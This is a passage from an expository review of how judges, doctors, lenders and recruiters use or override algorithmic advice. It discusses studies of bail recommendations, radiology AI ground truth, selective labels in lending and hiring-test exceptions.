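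Generative AI makes this kind of concealment much easier, since one employee with a phone can do it alone. *Configuration Work* reported that much of the use of generative AI at work is unapproved. Workers choose the chatbot themselves, use it when they need it and stop when it isn't helping, so it has few of the timing and workload problems that make official tools unpopular.

Employers may have good reasons to forbid the use of AI systems. One of Yu and colleagues' legal interviewees pointed out that chats with these systems are not confidential, and another said that disclosing client information could breach a lawyer's duties. Some employers provide an approved alternative. A clinician told the researchers that one institution had launched a secure language model across its hospital and that colleagues were trying it.

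Unapproved use is hard to count. The employer has no log of it, and surveys probably underestimate it because respondents have to admit to breaking a rule. A company that checks only its official assistant could find that few people open it and conclude that its staff dislike AI, when many of them use a different product every day.

### Why experiments miss unused tools

Experiments that show advice to every participant can greatly overstate a tool's effect at work. Suppose a tool disagrees with a worker in 100 cases, and she would switch to its answer in 45 of them if she saw it. This is the same rate as Kornowicz and Thommes's participants. If she opens the tool in only 20 of those cases, she will switch in about nine. An experiment that showed her every answer would measure a switching rate of 45%, however often workers at her company opened the tool.

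Multiplying the two rates gives only a rough estimate, because people choose when to open the tool. A worker who opens it only when she is unsure may follow its advice in more than 45% of those cases, while one who opens it only to satisfy her manager may follow it less often.

Researchers could make experiments more realistic by requiring participants to click to see the advice, as Snyder and colleagues did, or by running the experiments for weeks with many false alarms. But a participant who works alone for an hour has no manager to mislead, no established treatment to continue and, unless the experimenter forbids chatbots, no reason to hide that she uses one.

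Studies in real clinics also often fail to report whether clinicians consulted the tool. The Healthcare Economist blog quotes a 2022 meta-analysis by Kouri and colleagues of how much clinicians used computerised decision support. Only 12.4% of the otherwise eligible studies reported this, and average uptake in those studies was 34.2%.

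## How do accountability and blame change the use of advice?

A professional who consults an algorithmic tool still has to answer for her decision. If it turns out badly, a manager, a court or the voters may ask why she followed the advice, or why she ignored it. Expecting to be asked can change her decision even when she learns nothing new from the advice.

### A small model of a bail decision

Suppose a judge has to release or detain a defendant before trial. Let p be the probability that he would commit an offence or miss his court date if released. The judge can make two mistakes. Detaining someone who would have behaved costs her D, and releasing someone who then misbehaves costs her R. These costs can include a bad conscience, hostile news coverage or a lost election. The expected cost of detention is (1 − p) × D and the expected cost of release is p × R, so release is the cheaper choice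 when

p < D ÷ (D + R)

With D = 1 and R = 4, the threshold is 0.20, so a judge who puts a defendant's risk at 25% will detain him. Suppose the state recommends release for defendants like him. The judge can then point to the recommendation if he offends, which halves R to 2. The threshold rises to 0.33 and she releases him, although she still puts his risk at 25%.

If an experimenter asked for her estimate before and after the advice, she would say 25% both times, and the experimenter would record a weight of advice of zero even though the advice changed her decision. The opposite happened with the loan officer who moved halfway towards the software's estimate, because her estimate changed but her decision didn't. Weight of advice can therefore understate or overstate the effect of advice on decisions.

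McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, develop a formal model of this kind, in which a decision-maker faces an extra penalty for a mistake if she made it against the recommendation. Suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and the penalty doubles the judge's loss from a wrongful release, from 4 to 8. Her threshold for detention falls to a risk of 11%. If she learns something in the courtroom that puts the defendant's risk at 15%, she will still detain him, although she would have released him without the extra penalty. She doesn't act on what she learned, so McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that such penalties make people follow advice too closely.

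In their model, a recommendation to release raises the cost of wrongful detention. If D doubles from 1 to 2 while R stays at 4, the threshold is 0.33, the same as when cover halved R. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so decisions alone can't distinguish the two mechanisms. Cover is the more plausible mechanism for bail because, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, a judge's mistakes become visible only when she is lenient, since nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have behaved.

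McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should issue a heavily penalised recommendation less often, and should sometimes give none when it is uncertain. Withholding advice loses information but leaves the judge free to act on her own. These results come from a model in which McLaughlin and Spiess assume the penalty rather than measure it. They mention audits and public backlash as sources of the penalty, but show that it could also arise without pressure from other people, through loss aversion (the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains), if people treat the recommendation as their reference point.

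### What happened when Kentucky added recommendations

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a natural experiment to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. From March 2011, court employees in Kentucky scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a 12-question checklist. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The employee then described the case to a judge by telephone, and the judge decided on bail within a few minutes. Judges could hear the risk level but not the score.

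In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring method stayed the same. A judge who wanted to depart from the recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases up to June 2013. Before the law, judges set lenient bail, which required no money, in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. The new recommendation raised that share by about 15 percentage points, with no similar increase in high-risk cases. This comparison probably overstates the recommendation's effect, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional.

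Albright therefore looked at cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points differs little from one with 14, but after June 2011 only the first had a recommendation. The two also had different risk labels, and defendants just above the boundary were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, so she subtracted the earlier gap in lenient bail from the later one. She used the boundary between low and moderate risk as a check, since both groups received the same recommendation.

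| Boundary | Extra lenient bail just below it, before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

At the lower boundary, the gap before the law was about 80% of the gap after it. Albright infers that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the remaining 20%, she estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges set lenient bail in 16% of cases just above the boundary, so this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

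The range doesn't include ordinary sampling error, which matters because the period before the law lasted less than three months. Still, the effect is hard to dismiss, and a record of overrides would not have shown it. If lenient bail rose from 31% to about 46% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases, judges still departed from the recommendation more than half the time, and an observer in the courthouse could have accurately reported that they often ignored it.

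### Was it really about blame?

Albright argues that the recommendation shielded judges because some of the blame would go to the legislature if a released defendant offended. She points to judges in New York who told their courts that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. But the Kentucky data don't measure blame, and at least three other explanations would also fit.

The recommendation may have given judges information after all. Judges heard that a defendant was a "moderate" risk, which ranks him against others but doesn't give his probability of offending. A judge could have inferred from the state's willingness to release such people that they were safer than she had thought. Albright partly answers this objection. Among misdemeanour defendants with a score of zero, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%. These defendants had no criminal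 record, so judges hardly needed the recommendation to know that their risk was low.

Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, whether or not they feared criticism. The law also made lenient bail the default and required judges to give a reason for anything else. The reason took only a few words, but even a small effort may matter on a call lasting a few minutes. In a shorter summary on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions". That wording is safer because it covers obedience and effort as well as blame.

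The roughly 150-page law also made other changes. For example, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed the mix of defendants. Albright excluded those offences from her data, and the comparison with high-risk cases also controls for anything that affected all defendants equally.

More lenient bail did not necessarily reduce the number of people in jail by much. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), reforms in Kentucky and Virginia intended to keep low-risk offenders out of jail had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Some defendants can afford to post bail, so dropping the requirement doesn't always free someone who would have stayed in jail.

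### Elections and headlines

If blame affects how people use advice, judges should respond to it differently when they have more reason to fear blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compared bail judges who were up for re-election in competitive partisan contests with judges who were not. Just before the vote, the judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra scrutiny did not make the judges better at using the algorithm.

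Angelova and colleagues studied 38,953 cases that 55 judges decided from November 2016 to July 2019, according to their online appendix. Seventeen of the judges faced re-election in 2017. Over the whole period, judges released 67% of the defendants for whom the algorithm recommended detention. They usually felt able to overrule it, at least to release someone.

The judges may have used the algorithm as protection during the campaign, but the threshold model can produce the same pattern without any change in their attitude to the advice. Suppose an election raises the weight a judge gives to a wrongful release from 4 to 6. Her threshold for detention falls from 0.20 to 0.14, so she detains more people. Many of them will be people the algorithm also recommends detaining, because she and the algorithm both respond to risk. A judge seeking protection should also follow release recommendations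 more often, while a judge who has become more cautious should follow them less. The main finding concerns only detention recommendations, so it fits caution at least as well as protection.

Caution also explains why scrutiny can reduce the use of advice. Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) cites a finding from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. After a shocking local event, such as the arrest of a released defendant for a violent crime, judges handling unrelated cases became more likely to depart from the risk scores in order to be harsher. Departures may not improve decisions, since 90% of the judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Fear of a wrongful release seems to make judges follow advice to detain and reject advice to release. A single measure of reliance that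 pools both kinds of advice could therefore show no change.

Officials in immigration detention show a more extreme asymmetry. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study by Hausman, officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Fear of blame could produce this pattern, but so could a preference for detention. Albright reports that the agency's release rate fell by half after the release recommendations ended, which suggests that they had made some difference even though officers usually overrode them. But the agency's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the end of the recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

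### Having to justify an estimate

Judges don't face elections or receive recommendations at random, so an experiment is a useful check. In the judge-advisor experiment reported in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 online participants to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell. Others had to report it on an application for a small business loan, where a loan officer might question it. The advice came from either a valuation algorithm or an estate agent and was always 6% below the participant's first estimate.

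Among participants who knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, those deciding whether to sell gave its advice a weight of 0.53, while those applying for a loan gave it 0.72. The loan applicants had to justify their figure, which seems to have made them rely more on the advice. But most of the difference disappeared when participants learned that 90% of the algorithm's valuations were accurate to within $5,000. The weights were then 0.65 for the selling decision and 0.70 for the loan application.

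Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted the first difference. They suggest that people who expect scrutiny want advice that looks objective. To test this, they asked another 101 participants to value the house for a loan application and choose an adviser. Of those instructed to give an objective estimate, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% of those instructed to give an accurate one. The difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.07), but participants also rated the human as more prone to bias and the algorithm as more prone to error. People may therefore prefer an algorithm if they mainly fear being accused of bias, and a colleague if they fear being wrong.

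A weakness of the design is that the advice was always lower than the participant's estimate, so moving towards it was also the cautious choice on a loan application, where an inflated figure could cause trouble. Caution can't be the whole explanation, since the estate agent's equally low figure had a weight of only 0.58 among loan applicants who received no accuracy rate. But nobody knows whether loan applicants would have followed the algorithm as closely if its figure had been higher than their own.

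The pressure was also mild. Participants rated their concern about justifying the advice at 3.8 out of 7 in the loan condition and 3.4 in the selling condition, and no loan officer read the application. In accounting, where professionals do face reviewers, Aghazadeh and colleagues note that earlier studies generally found that people gave algorithmic advice less weight than human advice, especially when the risk of an inspection was high. An auditor has to explain how she reached a figure, and an inspector may not accept the software's output as an explanation. Accountability probably increases the use of advice when reviewers accept the advice as a justification, and reduces it when they want reasons the tool can't supply.

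### Doctors and malpractice

Many doctors expect that following an AI system will expose them to lawsuits, as some of Yu and colleagues' medical interviewees did. But according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), lay jurors in experiments in the United States are more likely to hold a physician liable for rejecting an AI recommendation. If so, the law creates something close to the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, and a well-informed doctor should follow the advice more often than her medical judgment alone would suggest.

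Two things limit how far this applies to hospitals. Researchers can't assign real malpractice verdicts at random, so the experiments measure how people judge cases described to them. Also, in many countries court-appointed experts decide whether a doctor was at fault. An expert who knows the tool's weaknesses may be more willing than a juror to excuse a doctor for rejecting its advice.

A doctor's behaviour also depends on what she believes about liability, whether or not she is right. In the interview study *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI recommendation. But one psychiatrist expected no protection from following it either, saying that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know."

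A doctor who expects blame whether she follows the advice or rejects it has no clear reason to follow it more or less, but she may have a reason not to look at it. If the software flags a patient as high risk and she disagrees, the record contains a warning that a lawyer can later quote. If she never opens the tool, there may be no warning on file, although a lawyer could ask why she ignored a tool that her hospital provided. Fear of liability could lead fewer doctors to consult the tool, while making those who do rely on it more. No study here tests this, but it would make a juror experiment and a hospital's usage log appear to contradict each other.

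The psychiatrist's view resembles the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's argument that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. Much of the public discussion after these accidents concerned mistakes by the operators and pilots.

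These cases show that blame can fall this way, but not how often it does. Famous accidents are not a representative sample of failures, and Elish does not compare them with failures for which the manufacturer or the employer took the blame. The operators she describes were also running machines, whereas a doctor or judge who receives algorithmic advice still makes the decision. Her argument is about what happens after a failure, so it doesn't establish that professionals foresee the blame or act differently because of it.

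If Elish is right about algorithmic advice, a recommendation doesn't protect the judge from blame, so R and the judge's threshold don't change. That conflicts with Albright's interpretation of what happened in Kentucky, unless the source of the advice matters. Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature, a public body that had announced its policy and could be held responsible for it. A hospital's recommendation usually comes from a software company that patients have never heard of, and the doctor signs the report. A recommendation may protect the decision-maker only if it comes from a well-known source that can share the blame.

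The breast radiologists' behavior remains hard to reconcile with any explanation based on blame, because even the threat of a lawsuit did not make them take their tool's marks seriously. Investigating a mark on a mammogram further is the cautious course, and a cancer missed at a marked spot ought to be especially hard to defend in court.

### When only the record changes

Accountability can also change how people explain a decision they would have made anyway. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts in 2022 and 2023, and spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of those courts. Hearings usually took about five minutes. Most of those he observed began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score didn't support the decision, judges said they were making it "despite the" score and briefly gave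 their own reason.

One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, had told him that the scores took too little account of certain weapons. Months later he watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing a defendant's low score. The man faced charges involving a gun with an extended magazine, and she ordered him detained because the charge outweighed the score. By contrast, Judge Hall said he sometimes cited the score to justify setting a bond when a victim wanted someone locked up and he disagreed.

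Several judges feared seeing a defendant they had released in the news, and judges in one county had a name for this, after the local newspaper. Judges faced no comparable criticism for detaining someone with a low score. Esthappan concludes that judges cite the scores when doing so is politically useful and set them aside when it isn't, which shifts some of the responsibility for an outcome to the tool.

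His interviews don't establish how often the scores changed a decision. Judge Hall might have set the same bond without a score and mentioned it only because it was convenient. Or, without a score, he might have given in to the victim, in which case the score changed the outcome by giving him a way to defend his decision. Hall himself may not know which is true. The hearing transcript would be the same either way, so a researcher who counted how often judges cited the score would record heavy use in both cases.

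## What happens when nobody can quickly say whether the advice was right?

A court or an employer can blame someone for a bad decision only if somebody can tell that it was bad. This is easy to tell in an experiment, because the researcher already has the answer and can reveal it at once, as Dietvorst and colleagues did after each practice forecast. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) varied the feedback about outcomes and measured its effect on trust in AI.

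At work, people may learn whether advice was right only after a long delay, only for some cases, or never. A radiologist who calls a mammogram clear may wait a year or more to learn that she missed a cancer. She finds out much sooner if she sends the patient for a biopsy, but doctors don't biopsy everyone, so hospital records hold definite answers mainly for patients who looked suspicious. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) discusses it for heart patients. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns neurological patients. For some of them, nobody ever observes recovery, so experts have to guess what would have happened. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) point out in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*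 that a patient who never returns to the clinic may have recovered, or got worse and gone elsewhere.

Missing feedback doesn't by itself make people reject advice. Logg and colleagues' participants never learned the weight of the man in the photograph, but they still moved their guesses towards the algorithm's estimate. However, they knew his weight could be measured, and most had no professional method of their own to defend. Radiologists do have such a method, and some of their judgments can't be checked by any comparable measurement.

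### Five tools that disappointed a hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent 11 months observing how a large American hospital decided whether to adopt five AI tools for radiology. They followed 23 managers, most of whom also read scans themselves, observed 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews. (The two breast tools were candidates for adoption, not the older tool that the breast radiologists dismissed.)

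The managers began with the published scores. For most tools, the score was the "area under the curve", the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The brain tool's score measured how well its tumour outlines overlapped with an expert's.

| Tool | Published score | Developers' "right answer" | Hospital's "right answer" in its pilot |
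|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region | An expert's outline, which a neuroradiologist revised | One neuroradiologist's outline |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |
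| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |

None of the tools met expectations when the hospital tried them on its own cases. One manager said of the brain tool's output, "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it." That error is obvious without a reference answer. The other poor results are harder to interpret because the hospital again treated radiologists' opinions as the right answer for most cases, and a tool can score well against one group of experts and badly against another without either group being wrong. Lebovitz and colleagues also describe the pilots mainly in the managers' words, so it is unclear how much performance dropped.

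### What the labels leave out

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the labels that developers treat as correct when they train and test a tool. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that these labels record experts' conclusions (know-what) but not the practices experts use to reach them (know-how).

Bone age is the clearest example. The developers labelled each X-ray with the average of three paediatric radiologists' estimates. But radiologists use different atlases and methods, even within one hospital, and the same radiologist may read the same hand differently on another day. Further tests can do little to settle who is right. Suppose, for simplicity, that a label averages only two readings, 10 years and 11 years. A tool that gives 10.5 is scored as perfectly accurate, although its estimate differs from both readings. Each radiologist can defend her figure by pointing to the picture she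 matched with the hand, but there is no such match to support 10.5.

The managers began by asking how experienced the labellers were and ended up doubting their own department. One said of the hospital's radiologists, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are."

The mammography tool had a different problem, an unfair comparison with radiologists. In practice, radiologists compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier images, and the managers regarded failing to do so as malpractice. But in the developers' comparison, the radiologists saw only the current image, so that they and the tool would have the same information. The 2021 paper lists biopsies as the tool's ground truth, but the 2023 article describes the labels as the opinions of radiologists who had looked at a single mammogram. If the labels came from biopsies, they were sound and only the comparison was unfair. In either case, the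 tool's published lead over radiologists is weak evidence of how it would compare with radiologists working normally.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, now recommends that the makers of health datasets state who chose the labels and how they generated them. This documentation would have spared the managers some investigation, although it cannot establish a true bone age.

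### What a lender never finds out

In lending, the outcome is eventually clear, since a borrower either repays or doesn't, but a lender sees it only for the loans it grants. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it as a graduate student when he advised a company that made very small loans.

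Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender. A loan officer grants 600 loans and refuses 400. The lender then runs the same applications through new software, whose decisions differ from hers on 250 of them.

In 100 of these cases she granted a loan that the software would have refused. Repayment records show that 70 of the borrowers repaid and 30 defaulted, so she was right 70 times and the software 30 times. In the other 150 cases she refused a loan that the software would have granted, so there are no repayment records to show who was right. If none of those 150 applicants would have repaid, the software was right in only 30 of the 250 disagreements, and if all of them would have, it was right in 180. It was right more often than she was if more than 95 would have repaid.

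The lender could guess from similar borrowers. Suppose 94% of the 500 applicants whom both she and the software approved repaid. At that rate, 141 of the 150 would have repaid too, and the software's advice would look much better than her decisions. But she may have refused them for reasons that were not on the form, such as a local rumour that an applicant's shop was about to close. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this hidden information as compounding the original problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests of credit software on approved applicants misrepresent its accuracy for all applicants.

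The same gap distorts audits of overrides. Suppose the software had been advising her all along and she had made the same decisions. The lender could check the 100 overrides in which she was more lenient, and would find that 70% turned out well. It would learn nothing about the 150 in which she was stricter, which might be much worse. The lender would also have little reason to investigate those, since, as D’Amour notes, a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant.

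Even a recorded outcome is weak evidence of whether a single decision was good. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) stresses that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because outcomes also depend on luck. Lending to an applicant with a 5% risk of default may be sensible even if he later defaults.

### How random assignment helps

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way around part of the problem. Suppose the lender shows officers the software's advice for 1,000 randomly chosen applications and withholds it for another 1,000. Without advice, officers grant 600 loans, of which 540 are repaid and 60 are not. With advice, they grant 650, of which 590 are repaid and 60 are not. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, but because the assignment was random, the two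 groups should contain about the same number of good borrowers. With advice, officers lent to 50 more of them, so they must have wrongly refused about 50 fewer, without any extra defaults. This works only if the advice has no effect on repayment except through the officer's decision.

The team ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, the instrument familiar to the judges Yacoby and colleagues interviewed. The judge's bail decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge did not see it and in 24.5% when the judge did. Override records lack the first figure, the rate of disagreement without advice. If seeing the recommendation never turned an agreement into a disagreement, it eliminated about a fifth of the disagreements.

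But the judge's decisions did not become more accurate. For missed court dates and new violent crime, following the recommendation every time would have produced more mistakes than the judge made with or without seeing it. The tool tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would have behaved if released, so frequent overrides in this court are poor evidence of irrational resistance. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so the value of an override seems to depend heavily on the court and the tool.

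### Feedback about the tool but not about oneself

People learn to trust or distrust a tool from the mistakes they happen to see. Lin, Kim and Tong (2026), in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, analysed 221,000 decisions about insulin doses and found that patients' use of the algorithm fell less after its mistakes than it rose after their own. The 2015 forecasting experiments had suggested that people punish algorithms for errors more than they punish themselves, which would have meant a sharp drop in use after the algorithm's mistakes.

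The team then ran a laboratory experiment that produced both patterns. The asymmetry favoured humans, as in 2015, when people made a one-shot decision, but it favoured the algorithm when they decided repeatedly. The field and laboratory results therefore seem to have differed because the tasks were structured differently. Lin and colleagues conclude that performance feedback is not a fundamental cause of algorithm aversion and may even increase use over time.

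That conclusion may depend on the kind of feedback that insulin provides. A patient can measure her blood sugar within hours, and she learns about both the algorithm's mistakes and her own, which were what pushed her towards the algorithm. A breast radiologist sees some of her tool's apparent errors at once, whenever it marks a scar she recognises, but she learns about the cancers she missed much later, if at all. She therefore has many more reasons to lose confidence in the tool than in herself.

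This goes well beyond what Lin and colleagues tested, since their patients were treating themselves and had no supervisor or court to answer to. But a hospital could test it by regularly sending radiologists the later outcomes of cases in which they disagreed with the tool. The sample would have to include the tool's false alarms as well as the cancers it marked and the radiologist dismissed, or the feedback would be lopsided in the other direction.

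### Three reasons for the same override

When a loan officer grants a loan that the software recommended refusing, the bank's records don't show which of three explanations is right. She may have made an error, perhaps because the applicant was charming. She may have private information, such as a contract the applicant has just signed that the form has no place to record. Or she may have a different objective. The software predicts default, while she wants to keep a customer who brings the bank other business.

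People who ignore algorithmic advice can seem stubborn when their goal is simply different from the algorithm's. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, a large field study of advice about where drivers should go, warns that algorithms that prioritize the whole system can conflict with their users' incentives. If a platform wants cars spread across a city, a driver who ignores its advice and stays near the airport may still be right about his own earnings.

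Private information is hard to verify, because people can sincerely believe they have it when they don't. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, investment experts trusted AI to make good use of explicit knowledge, which people can write down, but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge. That doubt would lead them to override some advice whether or not their own tacit knowledge improved their investments.

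Outcomes can only partly distinguish these reasons. On the measure the software predicts, mistaken overrides should turn out worse than the advice, and well-informed overrides should turn out better. But an officer who accepts some extra defaults to keep valuable customers would look just like one who makes mistakes. A more revealing test is to change something and see which overrides disappear. Adding a box for signed contracts to the software should reduce overrides based on that information. Making the software predict the customer's total value to the bank, instead of the risk of default, should reduce overrides that come from a different objective. Quick feedback should reduce mistakes, if the officer learns from it.

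One field experiment on loans suggests that evaluators override the model for both good and bad reasons. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports that evaluators were more likely to improve a decision when they disagreed with the model because its signals seemed inconsistent with the case, but that excessive disagreement made decisions worse.

### Language models without an answer key

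Managers now ask language models questions that have no agreed right answer and may never get one, which makes appropriate reliance impossible to measure. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) instead propose testing how well a recommendation holds up when the question changes.

Suppose a manager asks whether her firm should buy or lease its vans, and the model recommends leasing. The procedure has four stages:

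1. Ask the identical question several times.
2. Ask it in ways that leave the decision the same, for example with the two options in reverse order.
3. Add plausible details, for example that the firm has plenty of cash.
4. Move to a broader or related case, such as a charity that needs minibuses.

If the model switches to buying at stage 1 or 2, the recommendation has no warrant. If it switches only when details are added, the warrant is conditional, and the manager should find out which details apply to her firm. If it switches only at stage 4, the recommendation has basic warrant, and if it never switches, the warrant is strong.

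Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 questions covering 22 topics. People asked independently tended to agree more on recommendations with stronger warrant. This held for all seven models, and the link was statistically significant for six. Experts had sorted another 40 questions in advance by how much warrant they expected. On these, the average result moved in the expected direction for all six models tested, and a statistical test supported the trend for five.

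None of this shows that the advice is right. A model with a consistent bias towards leasing would pass every stage, and Vardi and Sedoc separate warrant from correctness. Agreement among people doesn't prove correctness either, just as the average of three radiologists' readings isn't a child's true bone age. The procedure is more useful for showing when not to rely on a model. If the model recommends leasing in one run and buying in the next, the manager has no reason to follow either answer. Some radiologists would fail that stage too, because their readings of the same hand vary between occasions.

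The procedure also tests the model, not its users. A manager who learns that a recommendation has only conditional warrant might investigate further, or she might ignore the grade, as the breast radiologists ignored their tool's marks.

### Do experts use uncertainty to protect themselves?

A sceptic could reply that experts have an interest in saying their work is too subtle to score. Lebovitz and colleagues themselves cite the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who described how professions protect their knowledge. They say a focus on know-how helps professionals fend off challengers who would oversimplify the work.

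In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) models how concern for reputation affects the use of algorithmic advice. In the model, following an algorithm can make a worker look less able, so some workers override it even though their own information is worse. They do this more when the algorithm is less certain, but honest experts should too. Finding that professionals reject advice mostly in uncertain cases therefore doesn't show whether they are using honest judgment or protecting themselves.

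Concern for reputation does affect behaviour in at least one setting. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, 450 remote workers categorised images with AI recommendations, hoping that a good report from an evaluator would extend their contracts. Those whose evaluator could see how much they relied on AI followed the recommendations less and performed worse. The images were equally ambiguous in both groups, so uncertainty can't explain the difference. But these workers were protecting their own reputations, which is not quite the same as a profession defending its control over its work.

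Self-protection explains the hospital managers' behaviour less well. They doubted their own judgments as much as the tools'. Three of the five tools moved towards possible use despite disappointing pilots, including those for bone age and brain tumours, where the hospital had no firm standard. One manager thought the existing way of measuring tumours was so bad that "almost anything would be an improvement". According to the 2023 article, the managers who objected to the mammography labels went on to design a new tool with the hospital's data scientists, which people trying to keep AI out would be unlikely to do.

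The three surviving tools measured and sorted, while the two that stalled judged whether a patient had cancer, which is more central to the job. That difference could also explain why those two stalled, and five tools are too few to settle the question.

Better evidence would come from giving radiologists the same second opinion under two labels, "colleague" and "AI tool". An expert who doubts that anyone can be sure of a bone age should discount both equally, while one who is protecting her position should discount the tool's more. The hospital could also vary whether colleagues can see who followed the tool, as the image-categorisation experiment did. It could also put old X-rays back in the queue without telling anyone. If a radiologist's two readings of the same hand differ by a year, a six-month gap between the tool's estimate and one of those readings is a weak reason to reject the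 tool.

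## What do override records show in hiring, lending and retail?

Employers often have records of overrides, such as a recruiter hiring someone with a poor test score or a manager changing a price that software recommended. These records cover real decisions, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, and employers can compare them with how long the worker stayed or how much the shops earned. This makes it possible to test claims from both sides of the disagreement. Overrides should be common if professionals carry on as before, as many ethnographers report, and many should turn out badly if people lose accuracy by rejecting advice, as Dietvorst and colleagues and Logg and colleagues found.

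### How often do people override?

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 unnamed firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test, an online questionnaire, rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. After testing began, 445 recruiters hired about 91,000 of some 400,000 applicants.

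For each person a recruiter hired, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every unhired applicant whom the test had rated higher. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants, with green the best rating and red the worst, compete for two jobs. If the recruiter hires one green and one yellow, she makes four exceptions, because four greens remain unhired. The most she could have made is 16, by hiring both reds ahead of the other eight applicants. Her exception rate is therefore 4 ÷ 16, or 25%, although one of her two hires went against the test.

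The average exception rate was 22%. Hiring at random from a pool with the average mix of ratings (48% green, 32% yellow and 20% red) and the average share of applicants hired (19%) would produce a rate of about 32%. By this measure, the recruiters' choices were closer to random hiring than to strict compliance with the ratings. Their true rate was probably somewhat lower than 22%, because the data show hires but not job offers. A recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green had refused the job therefore appears to have made an exception.

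The test still changed whom the firms hired. It reached different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare locations that had it with those that did not yet. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Recruiters often went against the ratings but were also influenced by them, so an ethnographer could accurately have reported the first and an experimenter the second.

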